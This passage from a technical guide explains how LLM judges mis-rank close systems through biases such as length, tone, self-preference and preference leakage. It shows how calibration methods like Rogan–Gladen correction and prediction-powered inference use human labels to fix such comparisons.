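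Some of the drop is unavoidable, because people may not have a clear preference between similar models either. Gao and colleagues therefore left out pairs whose human ratings had overlapping confidence intervals, but almost all of their judges still did much worse on close pairs. With GPT-4o as the judge on AlpacaEval, tau fell by about 0.25 when they kept only pairs within about 40 Chatbot Arena points of each other. At a 40-point gap, people prefer the stronger model about 56% of the time.

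The fixed reference model that a judge compares every system with can make close pairs even harder to separate. If it is much stronger than both systems, both lose almost every time and end up with nearly the same score. The WildBench benchmark uses three reference models. For pairs less than 2 points apart, Xu and colleagues found a tau of 0.46 with all three combined, but zero or below with each one alone. Using three reference models takes three times as many comparisons. When the team spread AlpacaEval's usual number of comparisons over several reference models, the results did not consistently improve.

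A high correlation across dozens of models is therefore weak evidence that the judge will correctly rank two of them that are close in quality. The company can't calculate a useful rank correlation from its own comparison because it has only two prompts, which the judge either ranks correctly or doesn't.

### Repeating the comparison with another judge

Researchers without human labels often repeat a comparison with a judge from another provider. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, tested how much this helps in a preregistered study, fixing their hypotheses and analysis before collecting the main results. They used 4,000 Chatbot Arena battles between nine systems, covering 33 pairs with roughly 120 battles each. In every battle, a user had already voted for one answer. Five judges from three providers compared the same answers in both orders, and the study counted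 a judge's verdict as a tie if its choice changed with the order.

Voters clearly preferred one system in 23 of the 33 pairs. The last two columns below show how many of these 23 pairs the judge also had a statistically significant preference in, and how often that preference matched the voters'.

| Judge | Cohen's kappa with votes | Kendall's tau with human ranking | Conclusions reached | Conclusions matching voters |
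|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 23 | 22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 23 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 19 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 17 | 15 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 14 | 7 |

Han and Kim predicted a median kappa below 0.6 and a median tau above 0.8. The median kappa was 0.22, but the median tau was only 0.67, so the prediction failed. With nine systems, a tau of 0.89 means that the judge orders 2 of the 36 pairs differently from the voters. A tau of 0.67 means that it orders 6 pairs differently, and a tau of 0.17 means 15.

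A judge can rank systems well despite low agreement on single battles, as Haiku and Flash-Lite did. But the judges with the lowest kappas also had the worst rankings. Some of the ranking error came from judges consistently favouring certain systems. For example, the Opus and Sonnet judges ranked Claude Opus 4 fourth, while voters ranked it seventh. With only nine systems, though, tau alone was not enough to distinguish consistent favouritism from random error.

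Repeating a comparison with a second provider's judge made the conclusions more reliable on average. Han and Kim tested this with the three cheaper judges, Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite. On average, 80% of a single judge's conclusions matched the voters', while 90% of the conclusions that two judges agreed on did.

All of this gain came from filtering out Luna's mistakes. Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed on all 23 pairs, including one that both got wrong, so repeating the comparison with the other judge gained nothing. Luna shared only eight conclusions with each of them, seven of which were correct. A researcher who started with Haiku and used Luna as a check would have gone from 22 correct conclusions to seven and still kept Haiku's one wrong conclusion.

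Without human votes, the researcher couldn't have known which judge was unreliable. Two judges can also agree because they prefer the same surface features, and *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026) argues that this is common.

Collecting more verdicts did little to help the weaker judges match the voters' overall preference. Han and Kim repeatedly drew samples of 25, 50 or 100 battles for each of the 23 pairs and checked how many a judge needed to match that preference in at least 95% of draws. Sonnet failed to reach 95% at any sample size on 6 pairs, Opus on 8 and Luna on 16. Haiku and Flash-Lite needed only 25 battles on 22 of the 23 pairs. The human votes needed at least 50 on 8 pairs, so where these two judges shared the voters' preference, their verdicts were less noisy than single votes.

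All three cheaper judges disagreed with the voter in 15.8% of the battles where none of them called a tie, compared with 3.5% if their disagreements had been unrelated. The judges may share a bias, or the voter may have made a choice that most people would disagree with. The study can't distinguish these explanations because each battle has only one human vote. Han and Kim also excluded battles that voters called ties, so every tie from a judge counts as a disagreement and lowers that judge's kappa.

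Unusual votes affect the rankings less, because they largely average out over 120 battles. But ten pairs had no clear human winner, so some of the apparent ranking errors may be on those pairs. The votes also record what Arena's users liked, which isn't always the more correct answer, so the larger Claude models may have been applying a different standard rather than a worse one.

Han and Kim dropped a sixth judge for logistical reasons after seeing the results of the three Claude judges. They also ran Luna with its reasoning switched off, which may explain its poor results. The benefit of a second judge depends entirely on Luna. The study is good evidence that changing the judge can change the ranking, but it doesn't show how often a second judge would help elsewhere.

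### Choosing the best of several answers

Some products generate several answers to one question and use a judge to choose which to show, a method called best-of-N selection. The judge needs a different kind of accuracy for this than for ranking systems. Given one good and one bad answer, the noisy judge from the earlier example would choose the good one 70% of the time, if it broke ties at random. More questions wouldn't improve that rate, because the judge makes each choice separately. The biased judge would always choose correctly between two answers from P, even though it ranks P and Q in the wrong order.

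*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 questions from 0 to 100. The correlation between its scores and the reference scores was 0.47 overall, but only 0.27 among answers to the same question. Choosing the answer GPT-5 scored highest for each question achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choices that perfect choices would have achieved. The reference scores came with the data set, so the study is better evidence of the gap between the two correlations than of how well GPT-5 matches people.

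The overall correlation was higher because some questions generally had better answers than others, and the judge and the reference tended to agree on which questions those were. This agreement doesn't help in choosing between answers to the same question. Landesberg suggests that overall correlation can still be adequate for comparing whole models, but if every model answers the same questions, differences in question difficulty cancel out of that comparison too.

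Ties were another problem, as GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs. On a separate set of 7,000 pairs, asking it directly which answer was better reduced ties from 60% to 4% and raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21% to 61%. The 500 very easy pairs in that set inflated the 61%. When Landesberg compared all four answers in pairs and accounted for the extra cost, pairwise judging did worse than single scores.

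Rescaling the judge's scores to match the reference more closely raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average across five judges, but it didn't improve the choices because it couldn't change the order of any two answers.

The validation answers should be as similar to one another as the answers the judge will have to choose between. Adding one deliberately bad answer to each question raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82, although the judge was no better at telling the other four apart. In a small pilot with 24 questions and all candidate answers written by the same model, the overall correlation was 0.70, but the judge's choices achieved only 2% of the possible improvement.

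## Judge errors that differ between the systems compared

The company's judge ranks the two prompts in the wrong order because it passes 40% of prompt A's bad answers but only 20% of prompt B's. It passes 90% of the good answers from each prompt. An error whose rate or direction depends on the system is called a system-dependent error.

### The judged gap when error rates differ

A judge's pass rate for a system depends on its sensitivity and specificity:

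judged pass rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

The true rate is the share of answers that the raters find good. For prompt A, it is 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 75.0%. For prompt B, it is 0.76 × 0.90 + 0.24 × 0.20 = 73.2%. Fiedler notes that the same formula holds for pairwise comparisons, where the true rate is the share of comparisons in which people prefer one system.

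With equal error rates on both systems, the judged gap is J times the true gap, so it keeps the right sign as long as J is above zero. If the error rates differ, there is an extra term:

judged gap (B − A) = J on B × true gap + extra term

extra term = A's true rate × (sensitivity on B − sensitivity on A) + (1 − A's true rate) × (specificity on A − specificity on B)

The extra term is what the judged gap would be if A and B were equally good. Here it is 0.70 × 0 + 0.30 × (0.60 − 0.80), or −6.0 points. The true gap of 6 points contributes 0.70 × 6, or +4.2 points, so the judged gap is −1.8 points.

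The extra term can hide a difference, reverse it or create one, depending on its size and sign. The judge's sensitivity is 0.90 and its specificity on A is 0.60 throughout the table below.

| | True gap (B − A) | Specificity on B | Judged gap (B − A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same error rates | +6 points | 0.60 | +3.0 points |
| Difference hidden | +6 points | 0.725 | 0 |
| Difference reversed (the company's case) | +6 points | 0.80 | −1.8 points |
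| Difference created | 0 | 0.80 | −6.0 points |

The judge is more accurate on prompt B, agreeing with the raters on 87.6% of B's answers and 81.0% of A's. B loses because the judge catches more of B's bad answers than of A's. An engineer who improved the judge by studying only B's answers could therefore make the comparison worse.

For graded scores, the judged gap between two systems is the true gap plus the difference between the judge's average errors on them. A judge that gives only system A an extra half point therefore adds half a point to A's lead.

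### More questions and higher agreement

With 500 questions, A's lead was not statistically significant. If the company had asked 10,000 questions and every rate had stayed the same, the judge would have passed 7,500 of A's answers and 7,320 of B's. The standard error would have fallen from 2.4 points to 0.53, the confidence interval would have run from 0.8 to 2.8 points, and the p-value would have been about 0.0007. But the raters would have found 600 more good answers from B than from A.

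The judge's overall agreement with the raters would still be 84.3%, which only loosely limits how wrong the comparison can be. When the systems have equal numbers of answers, the judged gap can differ from the true gap by at most twice the judge's overall error rate. The company's judge is wrong on 15.7% of answers, so the judged gap could be off by as much as 31 points. It is off by 7.8 points because many of the judge's errors cancel. Agreement would have to be above 97% to guarantee that the judge ranks the systems correctly when the true gap is 6 points.

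The company could check for this by calculating sensitivity and specificity separately for each prompt. But 200 human labels, split evenly between the prompts, would include only about 30 bad answers from A and 24 from B. If the sample reproduced the true 20-point difference in specificity, the 95% interval for that difference would run from about −4 to +44 points. The company would probably find no significant difference and might conclude that the judge's error rates were the same for both prompts. Fiedler therefore treats an interval that includes zero as necessary but not sufficient for assuming equal error rates.

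A real judge's J can differ greatly between the systems compared. In the biology comparison that Fiedler reports, one judge had a J of 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's.

### Length and tone

The judge's error rates can differ between systems when its verdicts depend on a feature that one system's answers have more of, such as length. If prompt A asks for thorough answers, its bad answers may be long and look careful, and a judge that scores long answers higher will wrongly pass more of them.

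Recent measurements disagree about how much length still biases judges. Norman and colleagues found a length bias of at most 0.010 among their 21 judges on MT-Bench, and below 0.005 for 17 of them. They say this is about a tenth of the effects reported for models from 2023, but warn that they used only one rubric and one way of measuring the bias.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) found much larger effects when it padded answers with filler. Two Gemini models and a Llama model preferred the padded version, with bias scores of +0.24 to +0.44. Claude preferred the shorter one (−0.12), and GPT-4o was nearly neutral (−0.04). When one answer had instead been cut short, all the models usually chose the complete one, correctly.

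Padding can also count against an answer. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, gave judges two correct answers to the same maths or science question, one of them clearer and more coherent. Padding the better answer shifted the judgements of all five of their 2026 LLM judges against it, even though the prompt told them to ignore length. Some of these shifts may be reasonable, since padding can make a clear answer less clear. But a company can't assume that a length bias will favour the prompt that produces wordier answers.

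Tone may also cause such errors, especially with cheaper judges. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone, such as cheerful or angry, lowered a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. These models were more biased overall than the 2026 LLM judges. If a company used one to compare a neutral prompt with a cheerful one, the result might reflect the judge's tone bias more than the quality of the answers.

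*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* gives an invented example in which length bias hides a real improvement. A student adds about two dozen style rules to the prompt of a tool that writes feedback on practice job interviews. The feedback becomes shorter and, by construction, 1.5 points better on a 25-point scale. The judge favors longer feedback, and on 60 interviews it scores the new version 0.08 points lower, with an interval from −1.15 to +0.98. Yet its agreement with the student's own ratings is 0.83, which looks reassuring. The size of the bias was chosen to almost cancel the improvement, so the example shows how a difference can disappear but not how often this happens.

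### Preference for the judge's own answers

Many comparisons include the judge model itself or a closely related model. On MT-Bench, for instance, GPT-4 gave its own answers the highest score. This could be self-preference, meaning that a judge rates its own answers more highly than they deserve, or GPT-4 may have written the best answers.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, tried to separate self-preference from real differences in quality by comparing each judge's verdicts with those of a panel of three other models. On a set of general instructions, Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answers to those of a Llama model 52.3% of the time, the Llama model preferred Qwen's answers 50.0% of the time, and the panel preferred them 54.5% of the time. Compared with the panel, Qwen if anything underrated its own answers, although a comparison with the Llama model alone would have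 suggested mild self-preference.

Small models seemed much more biased. Qwen2.5-0.5B gave its own answers a win rate 41.7 points higher than the panel did, compared with 2.1 points for the 14B version. Style appeared to explain part of the effect. When another model rewrote both sides' answers in the same attractive style, Llama 3.1 8B's excess win rate for its own answers fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. The panel agreed with human annotators 74% of the time on 100 questions, so it is a usable but far from perfect reference.

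Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that studies like this one do not separate self-preference from poor judgment. A judge can choose its own wrong answer because it recognises or prefers its own writing, or because the question is too hard for it. They take questions on which the judge's own answer was inferior and replace that answer with an equally poor one from another model. If the judge picks the replacement as often as it picked its own answer, its errors don't depend on who wrote the answer.

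They applied the test to 37,448 questions from four earlier studies, including the one by Chen and colleagues. It removed 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average, and only about half of the original findings remained statistically significant.

For example, on questions where the panel preferred the other answer, Qwen2.5-0.5B gave its own answer a 49.8% chance of being better, and it gave other models' inferior answers almost exactly the same chance. It was in effect guessing, and a judge that guesses will seem to favour itself if its own answers are usually worse. In the formula above, this kind of error shrinks the gaps between systems but doesn't reverse them.

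The 89.6% figure probably makes self-preference seem rarer than it is. It measures the drop from a raw error rate, which would be 50% for a judge that guessed, so a large drop is easy to get. It also counts reversals as reductions of more than 100%. For example, GPT-4 chose its own inferior news summaries 17.8 points less often than other models' inferior summaries. This error still depends on which system wrote the summary, but it puts GPT-4 at a disadvantage.

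Under the test, 7 of 11 judges still significantly favoured their own wrong answers on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions. The remaining bias was 19.3 points for Qwen2.5-72B and 23.3 points for Llama 3.3 70B, but only 2.8 points for Qwen2.5-3B. Larger models therefore aren't necessarily less biased, although Chen and colleagues had found that they were.

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They asked judges to choose between answers of roughly equal quality, then subtracted a baseline measured on comparisons that didn't involve the judge's own answers. Across 20 models, more capable models often showed no less self-preference, and sometimes showed more. Asking judges to compare answers separately on each criterion reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

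Yang and colleagues counted two answers as equal if their scores, averaged over two other LLMs, were within 0.25 points on a ten-point scale. Those two LLMs differed by an average of 0.54 points on the same answer, so some pairs counted as equal probably were not. Three human experts agreed with the method on 79.8% of deliberately difficult cases, which gives it some support.

### Models trained on the judge's outputs

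A judge can also favour a model trained on its answers. Developers often train a smaller model, called a student, on text from a larger one. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when the larger model, or a related one, later judges the student.

GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts, and separate copies of two smaller models were trained on each set of answers. The three large models (the teachers) then judged the smaller ones (the students) against each other. The leakage score measures how much higher a student's win rate is with its own teacher as judge than its average win rate with both teachers. If each teacher gave its own student 62% of the wins and the other teacher's student 38%, each would pick its own student as the clear winner, and the score would be 24%, because 62% is 24% higher than the average of 50%.

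| Teachers, also used as judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The leakage score only measures disagreement between judges, so the near-zero scores for GPT-4o and Llama don't show that these judges are fair. If both judges liked the same style, they could overrate both students without raising the score. The main experiment also had no human ratings, so it can't show which judge was closer to people's views when two disagreed.

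Li and colleagues repeated the GPT-4o and Gemini comparison with Mistral students to see how closely the judge had to be related to the teacher. Leakage was 23.6% when the teacher itself was the judge and 19% to 22% when the teacher had learned from the judge. It was 8.9% when the judge was a close relative of the teacher, such as GPT-4 Turbo for GPT-4o, and 2.8% with more distant relatives. Leakage also fell, to 5.2%, when the students learned from the teacher's preferences between answers instead of copying its answers.

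The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, but a small text classifier could tell the three sets of students apart 82% of the time, so the training had left a detectable style. In a later version of the experiment, rewriting answers to remove stylistic habits cut the score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. A judge may therefore favour its student without any sign of recognition in its explanations.

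This is hard to rule out because most developers don't disclose what they trained their models on. It matters more when the company compares its current model with a newer one than when it compares prompts A and B. Both prompts use the same model, so the judge's general preference for that model's style should mostly cancel, but the effects of any differences in length and tone caused by the prompts won't.

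### False positives at high agreement

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges* also simulated comparisons in which the true difference was zero. A test at the 5% level should find a significant difference in 5% of these comparisons, but with biased judges the false positive rate was often much higher. On graded scales, it was highest when the judge agreed closely with human raters.

On a five-point scale, the false-positive rate peaked when agreement, measured by quadratic-weighted kappa or an intraclass correlation, was about 0.80 to 0.90. It returned to 5% only when agreement was above 0.99. On a seven-point scale, the rate peaked at 0.92 to 0.95. With continuous scores, it kept rising as the correlation between judge and raters increased.

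This happens because random error lowers agreement but also makes a bias harder to detect. Suppose two systems are equally good, each answers 200 different questions, and the judge adds 0.3 standard deviations to every score for one of them. If the judge makes no other errors, its correlation with the raters is about 0.99, and an ordinary significance test finds a false difference about 85% of the time. If it also makes random errors as large as the true spread of the scores, the correlation falls to about 0.70, and the test finds a false difference about 56% of the time, even though the bias is the same.

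The fall at the very top of the five-point scale comes from rounding. A bias of less than half a point disappears if the judge makes almost no other errors, because each score rounds back to the correct whole number.

Pass-or-fail verdicts behave differently because every biased verdict is also a disagreement, so a higher kappa leaves less room for bias. The simulated false positive rate fell as kappa rose, but it did not fall to 5%. In a high-bias setting, it was still about 37% at a kappa of 0.81. If half the answers are good, that kappa means about 90% agreement, which still allows the judged gap between the systems to be wrong by up to 19 points.

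These rates depend on what the simulations assumed:

- The judge favoured one group over the other. When the simulated judges had no bias, false positives stayed at about 5% whatever the agreement.
- The most severe bias in the main simulations was 0.30 standard deviations, or about a third of a point on the five-point scale. Moderate bias was only 0.07.
- The main simulations used 60 to 400 items. A fixed bias produces more false positives as the number of items grows.

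The chance that a published result with a kappa of 0.81 is wrong also depends on how often real judges have such a large bias. The simulations can't show that, so 37% should not be read as that chance. Averaged over all the main simulated conditions with graded or continuous scores, including those without bias, the rate was 15% to 17%, depending on the test.

The paper also reports false-positive rates of 57% to 97% on real judge data, but these are weak evidence about comparisons that use a fixed judge. To make the test difficult, the experiment used a different judge for each group. Much of the difference between the groups was therefore a difference between judges, which a proper comparative study would avoid.

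### A false finding about essay topics

The same paper's best evidence about a fixed judge comes from 860 real essays by students in the United States who were learning English. Two trained raters had scored every essay for language proficiency from 1 to 5 in half-point steps. The essays covered four topics: being busy, distance learning, the impact of technology and positive attitudes. The raters' average score for each topic was between 3.06 and 3.15, and the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.47).

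The paper describes a hypothetical researcher who has the essays but not all of these ratings, and wants to know whether writing quality differs by topic. The researcher takes sensible precautions, such as averaging the scores that six LLMs from different providers give each essay. The judges' prompts include expert-scored examples, all from essays on other topics. For the validation, two people score 30 random essays from each topic without knowing the topic labels.

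The quadratic-weighted kappa between the judges' average and the human scores is 0.66, which is substantial agreement on the usual scale. Encouraged by this, the researcher runs a Kruskal–Wallis test to check whether the judges' scores for all 860 essays differ by topic. They do (p = 0.00019), and three of the six pairs of topics differ significantly after a correction for multiple tests. Essays on distance learning score 0.17 points lower than those on positive attitudes (p = 0.0003).

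The p-values fairly describe how these six judges score the topics, but treating them as evidence about the essays is a mistake. Compared with the trained raters, the judges overrated essays on being busy by 0.15 points and underrated those on distance learning by 0.06. These errors are small on a five-point scale, but with hundreds of essays they are large enough to produce a significant result. Averaging the six judges' scores didn't remove the errors, presumably because several judges erred in the same direction.

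To check that the validation sample wasn't a fluke, the paper drew 300 new samples of 30 essays per topic. The median kappa was 0.63, so the researcher would usually have been reassured. The false finding would have appeared every time, because the validation sample doesn't affect a test of the judges' raw scores.

These four topics were chosen because the trained raters' scores barely differed, so the example can't show how often judges produce false findings. The judges were also fairly small or old models by the standards of late 2026. But the example shows that blind raters, random sampling, several judges and a respectable kappa are not enough to prevent a false finding.

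The 120 human scores in the validation sample contained some information about the judges' errors on each topic. The researcher used them only to compute a single kappa for all four topics. A test that used the same scores to correct the comparison found no significant difference (p = 0.31).

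## Correcting a comparison with human labels

If human raters label a random sample of the answers that the judge has scored, a researcher can use these calibration labels to estimate the judge's errors and correct the comparison. Rogan–Gladen correction uses the labels to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity, then uses those to convert the judge's pass rate into an estimate of the pass rate human raters would give. Prediction-powered inference uses the labels to estimate the judge's average error, then subtracts it from the judge's average score.

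### Working backwards from the error rates

Rogan and Gladen published their correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, which also miss some cases and raise false alarms. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to LLM judges. The judge's pass rate depends on the true rate, the sensitivity and the specificity, so a researcher who knows the other three can solve for the true rate:

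true rate = (judged pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The denominator is Youden's J. The formula gives (0.75 + 0.60 − 1) / 0.50, or 70%, for prompt A and (0.732 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.70, or 76%, for prompt B. These are the rates the raters found, so the correction ranks B above A again.

Lee and colleagues also show which way the raw pass rate errs. It is too high when the true rate is below

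(1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity)

and too low when the true rate is above it. This threshold is 80% for prompt A and 67% for prompt B. A's true rate is below its threshold and B's is above, so the judge overrated A and underrated B.

In practice, the company has to estimate the error rates from labels, which adds uncertainty. The approximate variance of the corrected rate is

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × specificity(1 − specificity)/m₀ + t² × sensitivity(1 − sensitivity)/m₁] / J²

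where p is the judge's pass rate on n answers, t is the corrected rate, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of bad and good answers in the labelled sample. More judge verdicts shrink only the first term. Dividing by J² makes the estimate very unstable when the judge is poor.

To calculate the 95% interval, Lee and colleagues first add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts behind each error rate, and about two of each to the pass rate. This prevents a small sample from giving an error rate of exactly zero. In simulations of a judge with a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.9, using 1,000 judged answers and 200 labels, their intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals based on the raw pass rate almost never did, except at a few values of the true rate.

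### Subtracting the average error

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) starts with the judge's average score on the unlabelled answers and adds a correction from the labelled ones:

estimate = judge's average on unlabelled answers + average of (human score − judge score) on labelled answers

Suppose raters label 100 of the 500 answers from each prompt, and the rates in the sample match those in the full set. The judge's pass rate for A is 5 points above the raters', so the company subtracts 5 points from 75.0%. The judge's pass rate for B is 2.8 points below the raters', so the company adds 2.8 points to 73.2%. The corrected pass rates are again 70% and 76%. The formula also works for graded scores.

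Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, give the variance of this estimate as

variance of judge scores / number of unlabelled answers + variance of (human score − judge score) / number of labelled answers

If the judge makes many errors, the second term can be larger than the variance of the human average alone. The company would then get a better estimate by ignoring the judge. A refinement called PPI++ avoids this by adding a weight:

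estimate = human average on labelled answers + weight × (judge's average on unlabelled answers − judge's average on labelled answers)

A weight of 0 ignores the judge, and a weight of 1 gives ordinary PPI. The weight with the lowest variance is

covariance of human and judge scores / [variance of judge scores × (1 + labelled answers / unlabelled answers)]

This is 0.45 for prompt A and 0.52 for prompt B. With the best weight, the variance is never higher than that of the human average. But researchers have to estimate the weight from the same labels, so this guarantee is only approximate in small samples.

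The interval must include the uncertainty in the correction. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges* warns against subtracting the judge's average error and then treating every adjusted score as a human rating, because the resulting interval would be too narrow.

### Precision with 100 labels per prompt

All the methods below estimate that B is 6 points ahead, but their precision differs. The figures treat the two prompts' samples as independent.

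| Method | Standard error, A | Standard error, B | 95% interval for B − A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 4.6 points | 4.3 points | −6.3 to +18.3 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 8.5 points | 5.6 points | −14.0 to +26.0 |
| PPI | 4.8 points | 4.2 points | −6.5 to +18.5 |
| PPI++ | 4.0 points | 3.4 points | −4.4 to +16.4 |

Rogan–Gladen does much worse than the human labels alone. Lee and colleagues work out when it would do better, assuming unlimited judge verdicts. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, J must be above about 0.71. Just above that level, the method does better only when the true rate is near 50%. With a J of 0.8, it does better when the true rate is between about 17% and 83%.

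None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena votes met the condition, although the strongest, such as Claude Opus 4.6, came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval. When GPT-4.1-mini judged Arena answers, the corrected intervals for six models' win rates contained the true value at least 95% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 points wide.

The company can do better than the table suggests by having raters label both prompts' answers to the same questions and applying PPI++ to the paired differences. Dorner and colleagues note that the best weights for estimating the gap between two systems differ from the best weights for estimating each system separately. But choosing new weights for every pair of systems can produce a circular ranking, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

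### What the labels have to represent

Rogan–Gladen assumes that the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on the labelled answers as on the rest, but the share of good answers can differ between the two sets. PPI assumes that the judge's average error is the same in both sets, and that error usually depends on the share of good answers.

Suppose the company's labels for prompt A came from an earlier batch of questions on which only half of the answers were good. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the judge's pass rate on that batch would be 15 points too high. PPI would subtract 15 points from the current pass rate and give 60%, while Rogan–Gladen would still give 70%. Lee and colleagues treat this difference as the main reason to prefer Rogan–Gladen. But the earlier batch may have had fewer good answers because the questions were harder, and a judge may make more mistakes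 on harder questions. Labeling a fresh random sample avoids the problem for both methods.

Both methods also treat the human labels as correct, so any mistakes that the raters share remain in the corrected result.

A small sample of human labels may contain no judge errors, and PPI then treats the judge as perfect. With 30 labels, this could easily happen even if the judge were wrong 5% of the time. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges* suggests adding two invented items per system, one that the judge scores too high and one that it scores too low, and disclosing them.

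### Using one set of error rates for every system

The Rogan–Gladen correction can save money if the judge's error rates are the same for every model, because a researcher can then estimate them once and reuse them for each new model.

If the company pools its labels from both prompts, sensitivity is 0.90 and specificity is 0.69. With these values, the formula gives 74.5% for prompt A and 71.5% for prompt B, which increases A's false lead from 1.8 to 3.1 points.

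With shared error rates, the correction divides the judged gap by J. If the judge is better than guessing, this can make the gap larger but can't change its sign. Using labels from only one prompt has the same problem, because that prompt's error rates are applied to both. The company would estimate 78.6% for A and 76% for B with B's error rates, or 70% for A and 66.4% for B with A's.

With 500 questions, the 95% interval for the pooled correction still includes zero. With 10,000 questions, the same rates and the same 200 labels, the interval would put A ahead by 1.2 to 5.0 points. The company would then confidently choose A, the worse prompt, even though it had used human labels to correct for judge error and calculated a proper interval.

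PPI++ has this problem too if the company shares labels between systems. Fiedler shows that correcting one model with labels from another requires a PPI++ weight of 1/J, which makes PPI++ the same as the Rogan–Gladen estimator.

Fiedler tested this in simulations of a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity. One model was truly 5 points better than the other, and J was higher on the better model's answers. In the first set of simulations, Fiedler kept the difference in J at 0.05 and varied the overall level. The shared correction's intervals missed the true gap too often even when J was moderate, and missed it more often as J fell. Separate Rogan–Gladen corrections removed much of the bias but were very imprecise at low J. PPI++ with labels from both models kept coverage close to 95% at every level of J.

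In the second set, Fiedler kept J at 0.3 for the weaker model and gradually raised it for the stronger one. Once the difference in J reached 0.3, the shared correction had more bias and worse coverage than the raw judge scores. The simulation favored the separate corrections because its data matched their assumptions.

### Maths and biology questions

Fiedler then compared two real models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the multiple-choice test MMLU. The judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the correct option. The true labels came from the answer key rather than from human raters.

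The labelled sample was a random third of the questions. The shared correction used labels only for Qwen's answers, as a company might if it had labelled its current model's answers and wanted to test a possible replacement. PPI++ used either the same total number of labels, split between the models, or twice as many.

The table gives Gemma 3's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

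| | Maths, Mistral Large | Maths, Gemma 4 | Biology, Mistral Large | Biology, Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True lead | +0.3 | +0.3 | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw judge scores | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −3.8 (−7.0 to −0.7) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared labels | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −5.7 (−10.6 to −1.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate labels | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.8 (−8.6 to +7.2) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
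| PPI++, same number of labels | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | −0.8 (−8.3 to +6.0) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |
| PPI++, twice as many labels | −0.7 (−5.0 to +3.4) | −0.4 (−4.4 to +3.7) | +14.2 (+9.0 to +19.5) | +13.3 (+8.2 to +18.5) |

In maths, Gemma 3 and Qwen were almost equally good, and the judges showed no obvious problem. Mistral Large had a J of 0.40 on Gemma 3's answers and 0.52 on Qwen's, and Gemma 4 had 0.64 and 0.67. Neither judge's difference in J was statistically significant. Yet the raw scores and the shared correction both put Qwen significantly ahead, and the shared correction overstated its lead more than the raw scores did.

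Most of the extra error with Mistral Large came from using Qwen's error rates for Gemma 3. Fiedler derives a formula for this error, which predicts that Gemma 3's estimated accuracy would be 5.4 points too low. It was 7.3 points too low, and Fiedler attributes the remaining 1.9 points to chance in the labelled sample.

The results for biology were far worse. Both judges had a much lower J on Gemma 3's answers than on Qwen's, and the differences were clearly significant. With both judges, the shared correction ranked the wrong model first with high confidence. With Mistral Large as the judge, it estimated Gemma 3's accuracy at 24%, when the actual accuracy was 77%. Separate Rogan–Gladen corrections avoided this mistake only because their intervals were too wide to support any conclusion.

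PPI++ ranked the right model first but estimated its lead at almost three times the true value. Three of its four intervals excluded the true lead, and the fourth only just included it.

The labelled questions probably explain most of this. Fiedler's figures imply that Gemma 3 was right on about 81% of the labelled questions and 77% of the test questions, while Qwen was right on about 68% and 72%. Mistral Large's J on Gemma 3's answers was so low that PPI++ gave the judge's scores almost no weight, so the estimate for Gemma 3 stayed close to its accuracy on the labelled questions. All four PPI++ intervals used labels from the same third of the questions, so the three misses are closer to one unlucky draw than to three separate failures. The discrepancy is large for chance to produce, though, and a single split can't show how often PPI++ would miss.

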